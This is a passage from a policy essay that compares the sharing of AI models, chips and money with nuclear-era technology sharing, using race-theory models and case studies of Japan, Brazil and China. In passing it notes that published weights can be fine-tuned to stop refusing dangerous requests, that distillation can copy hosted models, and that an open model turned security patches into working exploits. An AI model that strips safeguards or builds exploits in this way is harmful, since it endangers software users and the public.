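Nuclear exporters could write physical limits into their contracts. The fuel in the first American research reactors abroad was enriched to no more than 20%, and an inspector can measure enrichment. Hatz and a co-author point out in a series on Atoms for Peace that AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material. That makes it hard to offer peaceful uses in return for a promise to avoid dangerous ones.

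For example, when a software company publishes a fix for a security flaw, anyone who can work out what the fix repairs can attack computers that do not have it yet. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before the fixes reached users. A company needs much the same skill to check its own repairs, so an agreement that allowed "defensive" cybersecurity work and banned "offensive" work would have to distinguish between uses of that skill.

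In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich objects that the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology was never as clear as people now assume. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where that line lay, and governments drew it through long political, legal and technical negotiations. India's 1974 nuclear test, which India called peaceful, fits her description well. If she is right, governments could negotiate a line for AI too.

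Hatz and her co-author suggest "if-then commitments" as a way to do this. Developers carry on unless tests find an ability that everyone has agreed is dangerous, and then they have to stop or add safeguards. The weakness of this approach is that tests can miss a dangerous ability if the testers ask the wrong questions, whereas a laboratory that measures uranium gets a definite answer. Users can also add abilities after the tests, by training the model further or connecting it to other software.

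### What the giver can take back

With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can record requests, refuse some of them and close a user's account. This makes access easy to stop, but the user keeps the answers already received and anything learned from them. A determined user can also collect a large number of answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique known as distillation.

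A government can stop future shipments of chips, but those already delivered will keep working for years. They lose value as better ones appear, so the supplier keeps some influence. A supplier that rents out chips in a data centre has much more, because it can reduce or end a customer's access at any time. Engineers have also proposed building controls into the chips, but Dennis and colleagues say these need much more research.

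The supplier has no such options once it publishes a model's weights, and users can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Nuclear suppliers never faced quite this problem, because someone who copied a reactor design still had to build the reactor. The Bucy panel had little concern about selling most finished products because buyers could rarely copy them. Published weights are also a finished product, but copying them costs almost nothing.

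### Who controls the supply

If a supplier cut off a recipient's access to a model, the recipient's loss would depend largely on how far open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones. Open-weight models were far behind in 2023, when Meta's Llama 2 scored about half as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in a comparison by SemiAnalysis, a research firm. By December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 had roughly matched GPT-4o.

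Estimates of how far open-weight models lagged behind proprietary ones in 2026 range from about three months to ten. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag has averaged four months since January. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag of six to seven months for hacking and related skills.

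The estimated lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate. All these estimates leave out companies' unreleased models, which may be further ahead.

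On these figures, a hospital that lost access to the best American model could switch to one less than a year behind, if it had or could rent the chips to run it. Switching would be inconvenient but seldom disastrous. For an army or an AI company in a close race, the same lag might matter a great deal. The United States is in roughly the position it was in with India over Tarapur, where France could supply the fuel instead, so its threat to withhold models is weak.

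Its position on chips is stronger. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China. Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese manufacturers to catch up eventually, partly because export controls give them a reason to try. They also say chip controls will matter less if slightly older open models are good enough for most business and military purposes.

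### Inspection and protection

Nuclear inspectors compare the material that entered a plant with what left it and what remains, and look for a difference. This does not work for software, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place.

Hardware is easier to check because training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and inspectors could count the chips inside. Chips are still harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. In a study included in Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker argues that inspecting AI could become about as manageable as inspecting nuclear arms if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Even then, inspectors would learn much more about who is training large models than about what people do with a model they have downloaded.

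Hosted access comes with a form of inspection, since the provider can see every request. But this means that the party sharing the technology is also the inspector. A foreign ministry that used an American model to draft its negotiating positions would be sending them to American-controlled computers. It would find inspection by an international agency like the IAEA easier to accept.

A security settlement is the condition that AI changes least. Japan and Germany still have American troops and guarantees, so the United States has the same reasons as before to tolerate their gains. China has no such settlement with the United States, and none of the AI proposals would create one. According to Hatz's review, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed because, by the 1960s, each superpower could destroy the other and both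 wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers have similar views of what they would gain from restraint.

### How sharing affects a race

Two states racing to build a powerful technology may each cut corners on safety because they fear losing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this worry. Participants in a simple game who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, though this is only suggestive evidence about governments.

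If fear of losing causes the danger, sharing should reduce it by making a loss less damaging. But sharing technology can also improve the laggard's chances of winning, and so give it a reason to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents the best-developed model of this problem.

In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each is at one of three levels of knowledge and may move up in each period. It can wait or deploy a version now. A more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning, but one at the limit of what the state understands is also more likely to cause a disaster. Only a state at the top level can deploy safely. Each side's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, 0 if it wins, and −*e* if it loses, where *e* is between 0 and 1. Stafford and colleagues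 call *e* the enmity between the two states, because losing to an enemy is worse than losing to a friend.

A much simpler version, with invented numbers, shows the two effects. The leader will have a safe version next year and waits for it. The laggard can accept defeat, which costs it *e*, or gamble on deploying its own version now. The gamble has a chance *w* of winning and a chance *d* of causing a disaster. If neither happens, the leader wins next year as planned. The average cost of the gamble to the laggard is

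d + (1 − w − d)e

which is less than *e* whenever *e* is greater than d ÷ (w + d).

Suppose that without help the laggard has a 2% chance of winning and an 8% chance of causing a disaster. It will gamble only if *e* is above 0.8. Now suppose the leader shares technology that raises the laggard's chance of winning to 10% and lowers its chance of causing a disaster to 5%. The laggard will then gamble if *e* is above about 0.33.

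| Cost of losing (*e*) | Risk of disaster without help | Risk of disaster with help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0%, because the laggard waits | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0%, because the laggard waits | 0%, because the laggard waits |

Help makes a very hostile laggard less dangerous, since it would have gambled anyway, but leads a moderately hostile one to gamble when it otherwise would not have. In the full model, closing the gap also lowers the risk when enmity is high and the laggard is already fairly capable, and raises it when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak. That model also lets the leader respond, and the leader sometimes deploys early to forestall a reckless rival.

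Money has a different effect if the laggard cannot easily turn it into AI. A promised payment that cut *e* from 0.9 to 0.5 would reduce the risk in the example from 8% to zero. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies a related race model to companies, where a promise to share enormous profits would narrow the gap between winning and losing. Sharing technology can also make losing less painful, but this effect has to outweigh the laggard's better odds of winning. If the shared technology in the example lowered *e* from 0.5 to 0.4, the laggard would still join the race, but at 0.3 it would stay out.

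The leader may also refuse to share even when sharing would make everyone safer. When *e* is 0.9, helping the laggard cuts the risk of disaster by three percentage points but raises the laggard's chance of winning from 2% to 10%. If the leader minds losing as much as the laggard does, its expected loss rises from 0.098 to 0.14. Stafford and colleagues caution against treating their results as a reason to help a rival catch up, and think working to reduce enmity may be better.

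Sharing safety research can backfire for a similar reason. In one of their examples, with *e* at 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version they can if the risk of disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Above about 20%, they can both hold back while one is ahead. A discovery that cut the risk from 21% to 16% might make a disaster more likely, although further improvement would reduce the danger. This suggests waiting to share some safety research until it can reduce the risk substantially, at least when the rivals are not already taking the worst risks.

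*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a companion model with more favorable results for sharing technology. The leader gives the laggard an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same, and the laggard stops its own research. This can work even where the commitment problem makes cash fail. The laggard knows that a leader that only pays money will stop once the laggard is too far behind to catch up. A laggard that keeps receiving technology could always rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

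The size of the gap matters here as well. In one high-stakes example, both sides keep to the deal when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing. Nobody knows how to convert a lead of a few months in AI into "discoveries", so we cannot use the model to tell whether the United States and China are at a suitable distance. It still suggests that a government that wants to share technology with a rival should hand over older work on a schedule and avoid large one-off transfers.

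### Five things to share

The table applies these results to the main things a government could share. The ratings of power are rough judgements and assume large-scale sharing.

| What is shared | Closest historical case | How revocable it is | How much power it shifts | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Marshall aid | Future payments only | Little at first, more if the sums are very large | The giver stops paying, or the recipient spends the money on its own race |
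| Hosted model access | American reactor fuel for Taiwan and India | Within hours, apart from what users have learned or copied | Moderate, and depends on limits on use | Sudden loss of a service the recipient relies on |
| Chips | Western machine tools for the Soviet Union | Future deliveries only, unless the recipient rents them | Large | The recipient trains its own advanced models or passes the chips on |
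| Model weights | Nuclear training at Argonne | Not at all once copies spread | Large for the best models | Anyone can remove the safeguards |
| Safety and defensive tools | American information about locks for nuclear weapons | Not at all for ideas, easily for hosted tools | Usually small | The tools reveal secrets or make a rival readier to take risks |

Each of these categories is mixed. A few hundred chips for a university would raise little concern, and a two-year-old model gives a rival little it doesn't already have. Defensive tools vary even more. Software that screens orders for synthetic DNA would be hard to turn into a weapon, but a system that finds flaws in a country's power grid is also useful to attackers. Ding's findings about nuclear locks suggest that complex safety systems would be much harder to share than simple ideas.

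The comparison between model weights and the Argonne training is the loosest in the table. Trained engineers could take knowledge home, but weights can also be copied a thousand times overnight.

### One offer to three countries

Suppose the United States offers foreign hospitals, companies and government offices cheap use of a leading model that runs in American data centres. The provider records requests and blocks those that appear to be for weapons work. In return, their governments promise not to let anyone train a model above an agreed level of ability without outside safety tests.

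If the recipient is Japan, the military danger is small. American forces are already there, and the two governments have argued over technology for decades without breaking their alliance. Japanese companies might use the model to take business from American ones, as they did with transistors and memory chips, but the United States has tolerated that before. Japan would mainly worry about a repeat of the June 2026 shutdown, and would have good reason to ask for a long notice period or a secure copy of the model in Japan. The United States could reasonably agree, because Japan would have less reason to build a substitute if it trusted the supply.

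Brazil has more room to bargain. It provides its own defence, has no quarrel with the United States likely to make them enemies, and can download Chinese models for free. If the conditions are too strict, it can let suppliers compete, as India did in the 1950s. The United States would probably have to settle for modest terms, such as reporting large training runs, and offer something that a downloaded model does not provide, such as computing power or training for Brazilian engineers. The United States would lose little by accepting such terms, because Brazil is far behind in the race, and in the Stafford model a laggard that is very weak and not very hostile has little reason to gamble.

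China would probably refuse an offer of access to an American AI model in return for limiting its own training, and the offer might be a bad idea even if China accepted. Chinese companies' models are only a few months behind, so access would be worth little compared with what China would give up. Chinese officials would also assume that American intelligence could read the requests sent to the model. If China did accept, its engineers could use the model to speed up their own AI research, or train their models on its answers, and the gap would narrow without any matching restraint. An older model would be safer to offer but worth even less to China. A narrower exchange, such as sharing tools for detecting new pathogens, has a better chance because each side would benefit if the other used them.

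The same technology under the same contract therefore poses a commercial problem in Japan, a bargaining problem in Brazil and a security problem in China. Contact also complicates the Chinese case by revealing how capable each side is. In the model that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) present in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but may cut safety sharply to win if they learn that they are close. Openness is still usually less risky than secrecy in their model, except when a small lead is enough to decide the race.

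### The case against refusing, and the case against selling

Supporters of sharing argue, with good reason, that refusal also carries risks. Hatz and her co-author warn that restricting chips could deepen divisions between countries and provoke the race it was supposed to prevent. Moscow lost influence by withholding the model bomb from China, and did not stop the Chinese programme. According to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware report on Mozilla research, Chinese models are drastically cheaper to use than American ones. A country that cannot get American models on acceptable terms will use Chinese ones instead, and the United States will lose the revenue, the usage records and any say over safeguards.

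Opponents can answer that a general-purpose technology may shift power even if every buyer is a civilian and keeps every promise. The Kama River plant strengthened the Soviet army in this way, and economic growth strengthened China's. A model that helps a rival's engineers design better ships, chips and factories would also strengthen its armed forces, without any violation for an inspector to report. Conditions on use cannot prevent this, because the growth the buyer wants also makes it stronger. Whether the seller should be concerned depends on how much each side gains relative to the other and on what the buyer is likely to do with its strength.

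The argument about competitors is more convincing for models than for chips, since a buyer can replace a hosted model with a free one that is a few months older, while good substitutes for the best chips are scarce. The argument about power is more convincing for chips, because a rival can use them for whatever it likes, including training its own models. A government that accepts both arguments could sell model access widely while restricting chips. Banning chip sales to China would still guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market, though allowing the sales would give Chinese AI companies the computing power they are short of.
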